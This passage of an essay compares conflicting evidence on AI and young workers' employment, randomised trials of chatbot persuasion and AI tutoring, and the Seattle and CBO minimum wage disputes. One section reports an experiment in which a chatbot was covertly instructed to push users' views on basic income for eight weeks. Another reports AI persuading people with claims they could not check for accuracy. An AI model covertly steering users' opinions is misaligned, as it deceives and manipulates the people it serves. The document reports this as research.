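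This is a good argument, but the same figures show that the decline was under way well before ChatGPT. It ran at roughly 5 points a year from mid-2020 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and at about the same pace afterward. Perhaps the pandemic boom was ending just as AI began to have an effect, or perhaps one slow change in the market for young office workers explains both periods. The data on this one gap are not enough to show which explanation is right.

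The choice of starting year also affects studies of unemployment. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in summer 2026, partly because they used four earlier summers and other groups of workers as comparisons. They say the pandemic makes any base year hard to defend, and that 2026 may be the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to show.

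### Education and remote work

AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell from 18 points to 9 and was only weakly statistically significant. In their other sample, which starts in 2021, the gap fell from 19 points to 6 and was not significant.

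Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If employers wanted fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, the adjustment for education is right, and the larger figure overstates AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, and if that is why graduates are struggling, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Dividing jobs by population caused the same problem in the minimum wage dispute, since people may have left a state because of the policy or for other reasons.

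One result counts against the education explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. The effect of education is also hard to estimate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves almost nothing to compare graduate professions with.

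Remote work is another rival explanation. Young staff may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would give employers less reason to hire them. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found, in data from Revelio Labs, that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappeared once they allowed for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on ADP's data, the remote-work link disappeared and the AI link grew stronger. The two teams defined "junior" differently, one by job seniority and the other by age, so the data may not be the only reason their results differ. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

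### How the Stanford headline changed

The headline decline in the Stanford study grew from 13% to 16% to 19% across its versions, but the third figure measures something different from the first two.

| Version | Data up to | Headline figure | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13%, adjusted for firms | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16%, adjusted for firms | not given |
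| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19%, simple gap | 19% |

The early versions, including Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared more and less exposed workers within the same firm. The simple gap adds up all firms first. An invented example with two employers shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| Young workers | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
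| Software company | 80 → 64 | 20 → 16 |
| Hospital | 20 → 22 | 80 → 88 |
| Total | 100 → 86 | 100 → 104 |

The software company cut both exposed and other jobs by 20%, and the hospital increased both by 10%. Exposed jobs did no worse than others within each firm, so the firm-adjusted gap is zero. Across the two firms combined, however, exposed jobs ended 17% below where they would have been if they had changed at the same rate as the others. If the software company shrank because its investors ran out of money, it would be wrong to attribute this simple gap to AI exposure. But if it shrank because its customers now write their own software with AI, the firm-adjusted estimate leaves out a real effect of AI.

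On the simple measure, the gap grew by 4 points in eleven months, from 15% to 19%, not by the 6 points the headlines suggest. For the most exposed fifth, the firm-adjusted estimate fell from 11.7 log points in the August 2025 version (a log point is roughly 1%) to 5.3 in the current data, which is not statistically significant. Both figures use the original rules for choosing firms. For the next most exposed fifth, the estimate rose slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8.

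The fall from 11.7 to 5.3 probably doesn't mean that jobs recovered, because the firm-adjusted decline was still growing in autumn 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match ADP's job codes to exposure scores, and filled in many of the occupations that were missing for about 30% of workers. They say that the firm-adjusted results are sensitive to these changes. The most exposed fifth of occupations no longer shows the largest decline within firms, which counts against the AI explanation, although the difference between that fifth and the one with the largest decline could be chance.

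The Stanford team disclosed all of this. They say they switched to the simple gap because it needs no modelling choices, which is nearly true, although they still had to choose the starting month and which fifths to group together. But the new measure gives a larger number, and they adopted it just as part of the older evidence weakened. A reader who saw only the three headlines would think the case had steadily strengthened.

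### Findings that can all be true

A 19% gap among young workers can exist while total employment stays flat. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths. Closing the gap completely would therefore raise total employment by about 1.2% at most, in a sample that grew by 6%. A change of that size would be hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's figures for the whole workforce, or in the national unemployment rate, which was 4.2% in September 2026 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

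Graduate unemployment can also stay steady despite the gap if young people find other work, and firms that buy AI can still grow if they were already expanding or took business from others. Even the Danish study reports that early-career jobs have declined in exposed occupations. So there is fairly broad agreement that young people are finding it harder to enter some white-collar occupations, and that total employment has not fallen much.

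The studies conflict over the cause. In Denmark, employers that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline in young workers' jobs, but in the ADP data the decline is concentrated where people use AI to do whole tasks. Anyone who attributes the decline to AI has to explain why Danish employers that adopted chatbots look like those that didn't. Interest rates and the pandemic are other proposed causes, but they would have to account for a gap that was still growing in 2026.

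### How AI differs from a minimum wage

Minimum wage researchers also argue over comparison groups, starting years and adjustments, but they have several advantages over researchers studying AI and jobs.

| | Minimum wage | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Set by law | ChatGPT's release, a firm's first purchase, or whenever the tools became good enough |
| Unaffected group | States that left their minimum alone | None that is clearly unaffected |
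| Size of the change | Known in dollars | Estimated from scores, surveys or spending |
| Repetition | 138 sizeable state increases from 1979 to 2016 | One technology that reached every state at about the same time |
| Stability | Fixed until the law changes | New models every few months |

Even knowing when a single firm started using AI may not help. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) notes that employers may cut hiring because they *expect* to use AI, before they have bought any. Researchers who treat those months as the "before" period will miss the effect. Studies of minimum wages can have the same problem because legislatures announce increases in advance, but researchers at least know the announcement date.

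Researchers also disagree about how many firms use AI. Kharazian and colleagues report that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI in a Census Bureau survey covering December 2025 to May 2026, while a survey of executives put the figure at about 78% in November 2025. The surveys asked different people different questions. Dube and Zipperer could require every minimum wage study to show that the law had raised pay, but a study based on exposure scores can't meet a similar requirement because it doesn't observe whether anyone in the occupation used AI.

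The rapid change in AI also limits how long any finding stays relevant. Humlum and Vestergaard's result could be right about the chatbots of 2024 and still be weak evidence about the systems that firms bought in 2026. Two AI studies that cover different years may disagree and both be right, because they examined different technologies, whereas two minimum wage studies that disagree about the effect of the same increase cannot both be right.

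Researchers might be able to repeat the test if places adopt AI at different speeds. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use it least. We'd expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the heaviest users may also be the states with the most technology companies, which had other problems after 2022. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers the whole story* reports that the team behind the California tracker gives a similar warning about its own results.

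Access to data is also a problem, as it was in New Jersey. ADP's records are confidential, and although the Stanford team publishes monthly results by occupation and shares its code on request, outsiders can't use either to rerun the firm-adjusted estimates. ADP also helps fund the Stanford lab, Anthropic measures the use of its own product, and Ramp's data cover only its customers. None of this makes the results wrong, but an independent team would need the underlying records to find a mistake like the one Card and Krueger traced to a single Burger King franchisee.

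Finally, a minimum wage study measures the effect of a policy that lawmakers can change. If economists agreed that a $20 minimum wage had eliminated 18,000 jobs in California, lawmakers could lower it. No study of AI exposure tests training, hiring subsidies or limits on AI, so even if economists agreed that AI had caused the whole 19% gap, officials would still not know whether any of these policies would get more young people into work.

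## Do randomised trials settle disputes about other AI harms?

Researchers who study AI and jobs have to search for a fair comparison, but for some other possible harms they can create one by choosing at random who uses a chatbot. In 2026 several teams published large randomised trials on whether chatbots change people's political opinions and whether AI tutors help students learn. Their headline results still look contradictory. A chatbot shifted opinion by 21 percentage points in one test and by 1 in another. AI tutoring raised maths scores in Sierra Leone, while grades fell in courses at an American university that introduced it.

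### What random assignment fixes

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In the first, 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona could use an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But students who practise more may also be keener on maths, and might have scored higher even without the tutor. If a lottery had decided who used Goblins, keen students would have been about equally common in both groups.

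Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a trial, but dropout can unbalance them. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a set of quick trials in science classes preparing for exams taken at 16, students with an AI tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students who revised as usual. But 929 students took the first test and only 644 took the second, with losses of 33% in the control group and 28% in the tutored group. The estimate is too high if the keenest control students left, and too low if the weakest did.

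People may also ignore the tool they are offered. Researchers usually compare everyone offered it with everyone not offered it, because dropping the non-users would bring back the problem with the Arizona study. Suppose a tutor raises its users' scores by 10 points and half the students offered it use it. The average gain among all students offered the tutor is 5 points, and dividing 5 by one half recovers the 10-point gain among users. This division works only if the offer itself doesn't affect students who don't use the tutor.

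Even with random assignment, researchers also have to choose the setting, which version of the AI people get, how much and for how long they use it, and what to measure. Two perfectly run trials can give different answers because the researchers made different choices.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems against human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings about 13 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, compared with about 8 points for champion debaters and about 7 for professional canvassers. In a separate test, AI increased donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional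 fundraising canvassers.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

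In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a different worry, that a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to influence users. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

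The covert campaign increased support for the chatbot's side of a proposed $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation increased it by 21 points. That is a change in the share of people on one side, while the 13 in the British experiments is a change in average agreement, so the two aren't comparable. Velez and colleagues also report average agreement on a five-point scale, where the open conversation produced a shift of 0.49. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a distance of four, so the shift is equivalent to about 12 points out of 100.

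| Study | Persuasion | When researchers asked | Shift on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One open conversation | Immediately | 12.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One open conversation | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation | Immediately | About 12 |
| Velez and colleagues | Covert arguments over eight weeks | End of the eight weeks | About 1 |

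On the one treatment they share, the two teams got almost the same result, in different countries and on different issues.

The covert campaign had less effect partly because users rarely encountered it. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60%. Even then, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 for people who heard the argument, still only about a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation.

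The rest of the gap may come from the covert arguments being weaker and from their effects fading. The covert mentions of basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas someone who heard a covert argument in the second week had more than a month to forget it. Among people who had an opening for such an argument in the day before the final survey, the effect on those who heard it was 0.14, twice the overall figure. That group wasn't chosen at random, so the comparison is only suggestive, but other effects also faded. In an earlier test of the same participants' attitudes to social media, the effect shrank by about 40% in three weeks, and the British effects had mostly disappeared within months.

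Neither study refutes the other. A campaign that can get voters to argue with a chatbot for 15 minutes should expect a large effect at first and a small one later. A company whose chatbot slips opinions into recipes and travel plans should expect very little effect and may lose customers. People in the covert persuasion group were more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

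The trials can't establish how often voters will have the longer kind of conversation when nobody pays them to. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and nearly 6% touched on politics or social issues more broadly. These shares are small, but the total number of conversations is very large, and people may use chatbots differently as an election approaches. Researchers can measure how often voters have these conversations by counting them, without another persuasion experiment.

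### Why tutoring helped more in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee

The trials of AI tutors differ more in what they tested.

| Trial | What students received | How much they used it | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini, eight weeks | 15 hours on average | +0.26 on a maths test |
| Tennessee | Khan Academy exercises with an AI tutor, two school years | Messages to the tutor on a third of practice days, for the median student | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a maths test |
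| University of Maryland | An AI study assistant on course websites, one term | 15% of students ever used it | −0.37 in final grades among sections of the same course |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the Sierra Leone trial, which covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used Gemini in about half of their maths lessons. In those lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Google makes the product and ran the trial, but an outside organisation wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, which removes the most obvious way to bias the result.

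*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 Tennessee middle schools where some grades used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during remedial maths sessions. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were clicks on suggested prompts or replies such as "idk".

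The two trials therefore differed in how long students used the software and what it was compared with. Students in Sierra Leone used it for more than three times as long each week, in place of ordinary lessons in a country with too few qualified teachers. The Tennessee control group already had small-group teaching and often other maths software. The students also differed, because Tennessee's trial enrolled those who were behind in maths. In Sierra Leone, students who started out weaker gained less. Google's estimates imply a gain of only 0.06 for a student one standard deviation below the average, compared with about 0.45 for one the same distance above.

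The results may not even conflict statistically. The plausible range in Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, and Tennessee's estimate falls inside it.

Neither trial measured the effect of the AI alone. Along with Gemini, classrooms in Sierra Leone got shared devices and a new kind of lesson, and students in Tennessee got Khan Academy's exercises along with Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains they found resemble those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, but that comparison relies on another study that did not use random assignment. To isolate the tutor's effect, a trial would have to give both groups the same exercises but only one group the AI tutor.

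A single trial can also produce several estimates of the effect. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, "anchors" on a larger figure from the Tennessee trial. That figure, 0.14, is the implied effect of a full year of active participation. The lower figure averages over everyone assigned to the program, including students who left remedial maths. A school district deciding what to buy should look at the lower figure, because it will pay for those students too. A parent whose child will attend all year has reason to prefer 0.14.

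Converting effects into months of learning adds confusion. Accelerate, the organisation that commissioned the Arizona study, equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three extra months. At that rate, the Sierra Leone gain would be about seven months. Google puts the same gain at 1.2 to 1.7 years because its conversion is based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where students usually learn less in a year.

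### Lower grades from a tool that few students used

The Maryland result is harder to explain. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI study assistant to their courses in autumn 2025. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for that difference was weaker. The abstract of the October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), gives only the 0.37 figure.

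In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and around 40% of those used it only once. The assistant also rarely acted as a tutor, because it gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer by the end of the term.

The division used for the persuasion trial shows how odd this result is. If the whole fall in grades came from the students who used the assistant, their grades must have dropped by 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which would mean a drop of 6 standard deviations among users. Most users opened the assistant only once or twice, so it could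 not have caused drops this large.

Either the assistant affected students who never used it, or something other than the assistant lowered the grades. Instructors who had it might have set fewer online quizzes, for example, or answered fewer questions themselves. The lower grades could also be due to chance, because the trial had 2,379 students but only 30 instructors. An instructor's marking affects a whole class, so a few strict markers in one group could lower its average. Card and Krueger's comparison had a similar weakness, with hundreds of restaurants but only two states.

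Liu and colleagues found that students who used the assistant were more likely than classmates who didn't to report asking their instructors fewer questions. This fits the idea that the assistant replaced better ways of learning, but students chose whether to use it, so the comparison has the same problem as the one in Arizona.

Another university trial found the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own AI tools, and exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. The exams were mostly supervised and on paper, so students couldn't use AI to answer them. Exam scores also exclude homework and participation, which count towards course grades. Better tools or the choice of outcome measure could explain the difference from Maryland.

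### Choosing what to measure

The same trial can show a benefit or a harm, depending on which outcome is measured. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm.

Randomised trials of other AI harms need to be interpreted with the same care. A trial showing that a chatbot helps novices answer written questions about biology wouldn't prove that it helps them in a laboratory, where they also need practical skill. Researchers can randomly assign who gets a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or emotional support, but not who comes to depend on it. If the heaviest users end the trial lonelier than the others, the chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may have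 used it more. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would also need to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot.

### Testing a product that keeps changing

The Maryland assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The trial took place in autumn 2025, and the paper appeared in October 2026, more than two years after the model's release.

AI models can differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A result for "AI" is therefore an average over the models the researchers picked.

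Researchers have tried several ways around this. Google switched models during its trial, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. This reflects how schools use software, but the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Short trials also produce answers sooner, but they miss later effects. Teachers in Sierra Leone described students rushing to class for their Gemini lessons, and eight weeks isn't long enough to know whether that would last.

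*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigns people preparing for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It adds new AI tutors as they become available, so its estimates can stay current without starting again for each model. Overall, students learned about as much from AI as from human tutors. Its scope is narrower than the Tennessee trial's, though, because a tutor that works well in arranged lessons may do little for a student who never asks it for help.

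Findings about how people behave may stay valid longer than findings about what a model can do. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically because students weren't opening it themselves. Students still in the remedial program had about as many chats per week that spring as they'd had the previous autumn. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have changed that, though a tutor that started the conversation or used a voice might have.

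The number of trials is also growing quickly. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review, counted 20 causal studies of AI in education in March and 52 in November. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and the review warns against applying the findings broadly. An education minister could find a trial to support almost any policy on AI tutors. It would be more useful to find one where the students, the amount of use and the alternative to AI are similar to those in the minister's own schools.

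### The disagreements that remain

Differences in whether the chatbot argues openly, how long people talk to it and when researchers measure the effect explain most of the dispute about persuasion. The disagreement between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials has a similar explanation. One tested Gemini lessons for a whole class and the other tested a chat window that students could ignore, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect.

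The Maryland dispute is a factual one about whether adding the assistant lowered grades. Nobody has yet explained how it could have done so much damage when 85% of students never opened it. Researchers could test whether it did by repeating the trial with many more instructors, recording any changes in how they teach, and giving every section of a course the same exam, marked by people who don't know which students had the assistant. A university can rerun a trial next term, whereas Card and Krueger could not repeat New Jersey's minimum wage increase under better conditions.

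Meanwhile, the university had to decide whether to offer the assistant to all 40,000 students. According to Barshay, its provost had asked for the trial before doing so. Whether the true effect on grades was −0.37 or zero hardly matters for that decision, because neither is a reason to expect that simply switching the assistant on would improve grades.

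## How do politicians and advocates use conflicting studies?

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that people who disagree about economic policy mostly disagree about what it will do. In his first example, the minimum wage, he wrote that both sides wanted workers to earn a living wage (*The Methodology of Positive Economics*, 1966 printing). Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would reduce poverty, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. Better evidence on those predictions should therefore bring the two sides closer together.

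Friedman limited this claim to "disinterested citizens" and said research could eliminate their differences only "in principle". He also warned that both experts and laymen are tempted to reject findings when they dislike the policy that seems to follow.

A critic of minimum wages, writing for the Cato Institute, calls Friedman "dead wrong" about how far evidence would settle the matter, and argues that hundreds of studies have given each side more to cite. The article is also an example of the problem, because the critic estimates that more than 95% of published studies found job losses, while Neumark and Shirley, who are also on the sceptical side, counted 79%.

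Friedman's own public arguments fell short of his method too. In a 1966 *Newsweek* column that the Cato article quotes, he blamed the 1956 increase in the minimum wage to $1 an hour for unemployment among black teenage boys, which reached 24% within two years. But the United States was in recession for part of 1957 and 1958, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the recession from that of the wage increase.

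*Why Friedman's methodology did not generate consensus among economists?* suggests one reason why evidence didn't bring economists to agree. Friedman let them define their categories case by case, so anyone who disliked a result could say the researchers had classified the data wrongly. Two studies of Seattle's minimum wage led to this kind of argument over which jobs to count as low-paid.

### Two studies of Seattle, six days apart

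In June 2014 Seattle passed a law raising its minimum wage in steps to $15 an hour. For large employers, the minimum went from $9.47 to $11 in April 2015 and to $13 in January 2016. The city helped fund a team at the University of Washington to study the effects.

On June 20, 2017, Michael Reich's team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the law had raised restaurant workers' pay without a detectable effect on the number of restaurant jobs. On June 26, the Washington team estimated in *Minimum Wage Increases, Wages, and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2017) that the second increase had raised hourly pay in low-wage jobs by about 3% but cut the hours worked in them by about 9%. By these estimates, total pay in those jobs fell by about 6%, and low-paid workers lost an average of $125 a month.

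| | Berkeley | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs studied | Restaurant jobs at every wage | Jobs in all industries paying under $19 an hour, at firms with one location |
| Data | Public federal totals | State records of each worker's pay and hours |
| Comparison | Weighted mixture of counties in Washington and other states | Weighted mixture of other parts of Washington |
| Result | Higher pay, no detectable change in jobs | Higher hourly pay, larger fall in hours |

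Jardim and colleagues and the Berkeley team both estimated an effect of zero on restaurant jobs at every wage, the only outcome they both measured. Jardim and colleagues found larger losses when they looked only at low-wage restaurant jobs or counted hours instead of workers.

Each approach can mislead. Restaurant totals include chefs and managers who earn far more than the minimum, so the totals can hide losses among dishwashers. A $19 cutoff can overstate losses, because a job drops out of the count when a cook's pay rises from $18.50 to $19.50, although nobody has lost it. Seattle was booming, with employment up nearly 15% in the two years after the law passed. If the boom raised pay faster there than in the rest of the state, the Washington method would count some of those raises as lost hours.

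Reich objected that the Washington team had left out businesses with several locations, which employ a large share of low-paid workers. Jardim and colleagues had acknowledged this gap but cited survey evidence that such businesses were, if anything, more likely to report cutting staff. Jacob Vigdor, one of the Washington researchers, told the newspaper Seattle Weekly that the Berkeley team had only summaries of the data his team could see in full. The Daily Herald reprinted the article under the headline *Dueling studies renew debate over Seattle's $15 minimum wage*.

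Advocates picked the objections that suited them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Guide to New Research on Seattle's Minimum Wage* accepted that Berkeley's results were correct within their scope, but called the data "too shallow". The Economic Policy Institute's *The "high road" Seattle labor market and the effects of the minimum wage increase* blamed the Washington team's results on limited data and faulty methods. Both criticisms had some merit, but someone who relied on either organisation would have learned mainly about the weaknesses of one study.

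### The mayor's office and the timing

Seattle's mayor, Ed Murray, had signed the minimum wage law, and his staff knew an unfavourable study was coming. They had asked Reich to review early drafts of the Washington paper, and the Berkeley report originally stated on its front page that the mayor's office had requested it.

Seattle Weekly's *Emails Show Mayor's Office and Berkeley Economist Coordinated Release of Favorable Minimum Wage Study* describes how closely the two worked together, based on emails the newspaper obtained. On June 19 Reich wrote that the mayor's office wanted to release the report the next day, the third anniversary of the law, and that he was still revising it. A public relations firm paid by the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for higher minimum wages, found an Associated Press reporter to take the story as an exclusive. One of Murray's advisers asked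 Reich to keep criticism of the Washington study out of the press release, so that the good news wouldn't serve as "a teaser" for it.

Reich's criticism came out a week later, in a memo to the mayor's office dated June 26, 2017, and marked for release at 5 a.m. that day. The office had asked him to comment on the Washington paper.

Seattle Weekly found nothing in the emails to suggest that Reich had manipulated data or findings. But Crowe (2017), in the conservative Daily Signal, ran the headline *Emails Show Seattle Mayor's Office Manipulated a Minimum Wage Study for Political Benefit*. Crowe got the emails from the Employment Policies Institute, which had collected restaurant payroll data in New Jersey two decades earlier.

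People also disputed whether the city had paid for the Washington paper. Fortune (2017) reported that the city had commissioned it, but the mayor's spokesman said in a Seattle Weekly article, which The Daily Herald reprinted, that it was not part of the work the city funded. In the paper, the researchers thank the city and several foundations for funding their wider project, so city money supported the team whether or not it paid for this paper.

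Asking a second economist to check the methods was reasonable, but Murray's June 20 press release overstated the Berkeley team's findings. It said the law had raised pay "without any negative impacts on employment". The team had studied only restaurants and found an employment effect it couldn't distinguish from zero. Murray's office also knew of contrary evidence and chose not to mention it.

### What the Washington team found later

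Five years later, the final version of the Washington study, *Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment* (Jardim, Long and colleagues, 2022), added an analysis that followed individual Seattle workers and matched them with similar workers elsewhere in the state. Seattle workers who already had low-wage jobs were no less likely than their matches to stay employed. Their hours fell at first, but the effect faded, and by the end of the period they earned $10 to $12 a week more than their matches.

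That is a gain of roughly $43 to $52 a month, whereas the 2017 headline estimate was a loss of $125. The figures describe different groups, since the earlier one covered all low-wage jobs, including those newcomers might have taken. But the team also revised its estimate for low-wage jobs as a whole and no longer found a statistically significant effect on total pay. It said its original method probably overstated the losses because some jobs had moved above the pay cutoff.

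The newer results also complicated the case for the law. Less experienced workers lost a larger share of their hours, and fewer new workers entered low-wage jobs. Jardim and colleagues concluded that both sides' accounts were true, since experienced workers earned more and people seeking a first job had fewer chances.

The 2017 paper already included some of this. Its introduction mentioned the team's earlier finding that experienced workers' earnings had held steady or risen slightly, and suggested that newcomers might be bearing the losses. It also warned against applying the result to smaller increases or to state and federal laws. A politician could therefore have described the evidence fairly from the start.

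### One neutral report, two sets of numbers

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for the US Congress, had to turn the conflicting research into a single forecast in 2014, 2019 and 2021. Doug Elmendorf, then its director, presented the first in *Testimony on Increasing the Minimum Wage*. The others appeared in *The Effects on Employment and Family Income of Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage* (2019) and *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*.

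| Proposed federal minimum | Jobs lost | Workers below the new minimum due a raise | People moved out of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.10 by 2016 (2014 forecast) | 500,000 | 16.5 million | 900,000 |
| $15 by 2025 (2019 forecast) | 1.3 million (median) | 17 million | 1.3 million |
| $15 by 2025 (2021 forecast) | 1.4 million (average) | 17 million | 900,000 |

For its 2019 forecast, CBO collected 11 studies of workers whose pay was directly affected by a minimum wage. Their estimates of the own-wage elasticity ranged from 0.4, which means a gain in jobs, to −1.7. Two studies, including the Washington team's work on Seattle, found −1.7. The median was −0.2 and the mean was about −0.55, and CBO chose −0.25.

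The choice involved considerable judgment. CBO noted that dropping the middle study would make the median jump to −0.55. It stayed near −0.2 partly because it thought journals favoured significant results and partly because several of the studies examined unusually large increases. It then multiplied −0.25 by 1.5, since studies that followed workers longer tended to find larger losses, and made further adjustments for the size of the proposed increase. CBO decided against weighting the studies by their statistical precision because it thought the main uncertainty was about their design.

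CBO also thought the true elasticity could be much worse than its estimate but only slightly better. It therefore gave a two-thirds chance that the $15 minimum would eliminate between about zero and 3.7 million jobs. In 2014, the equivalent range was from a very slight loss to a loss of 1 million jobs.

Republicans quoted the top of the 2019 range. According to ThinkProgress, a left-leaning outlet, Representative Steve Womack said the bill could eliminate "up to 3.7 million" jobs, and Kevin McCarthy, the party's leader in the House, tweeted the same figure. Neither statement is false, but if losses above and below the range were equally likely, the chance of losing that many jobs or more was about one in six. Steve Scalise, another Republican leader, went further in Fox Business' *Republicans slam Democrats' $15 minimum wage bill*, comparing the loss to everyone in Oklahoma losing their job,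 as if 3.7 million were the expected figure.

Democrats also chose the top of a range. Bobby Scott, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Education and Labor, said in *Chairman Scott Statement on CBO Report on Minimum Wage* (2019) that "up to 27 million" workers would get a raise. That figure includes 10 million people who already earned slightly more than $15, only some of whom CBO expected to gain. Scott called the job estimates "imprecise" but didn't say the same of the estimates for pay and poverty, which depended on them. He also said that according to CBO the bill would boost economic growth, but CBO's report said that a $15 minimum would slightly reduce the nation's output.

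In 2014 the two sides in the minimum wage debate used different units as well as different figures. The White House's *Congressional Budget Office Report Finds Minimum Wage Lifts Wages for 16.5 Million Workers* gave the number of people who would get a raise, but described the job losses only as 0.3% of employment, without mentioning that this meant 500,000 jobs. It said that the loss could be close to zero, but not that it could be 1 million.

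The White House also said that CBO's job estimate didn't reflect the consensus among economists. The objection was odd because the University of Chicago's panel had split almost evenly the year before over whether a $9 minimum would make jobs noticeably harder to find. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, conceded to reporters that economists disagreed about how to read the research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on federal minimum wage of $10.10 heats up debate in Congress* (2014).

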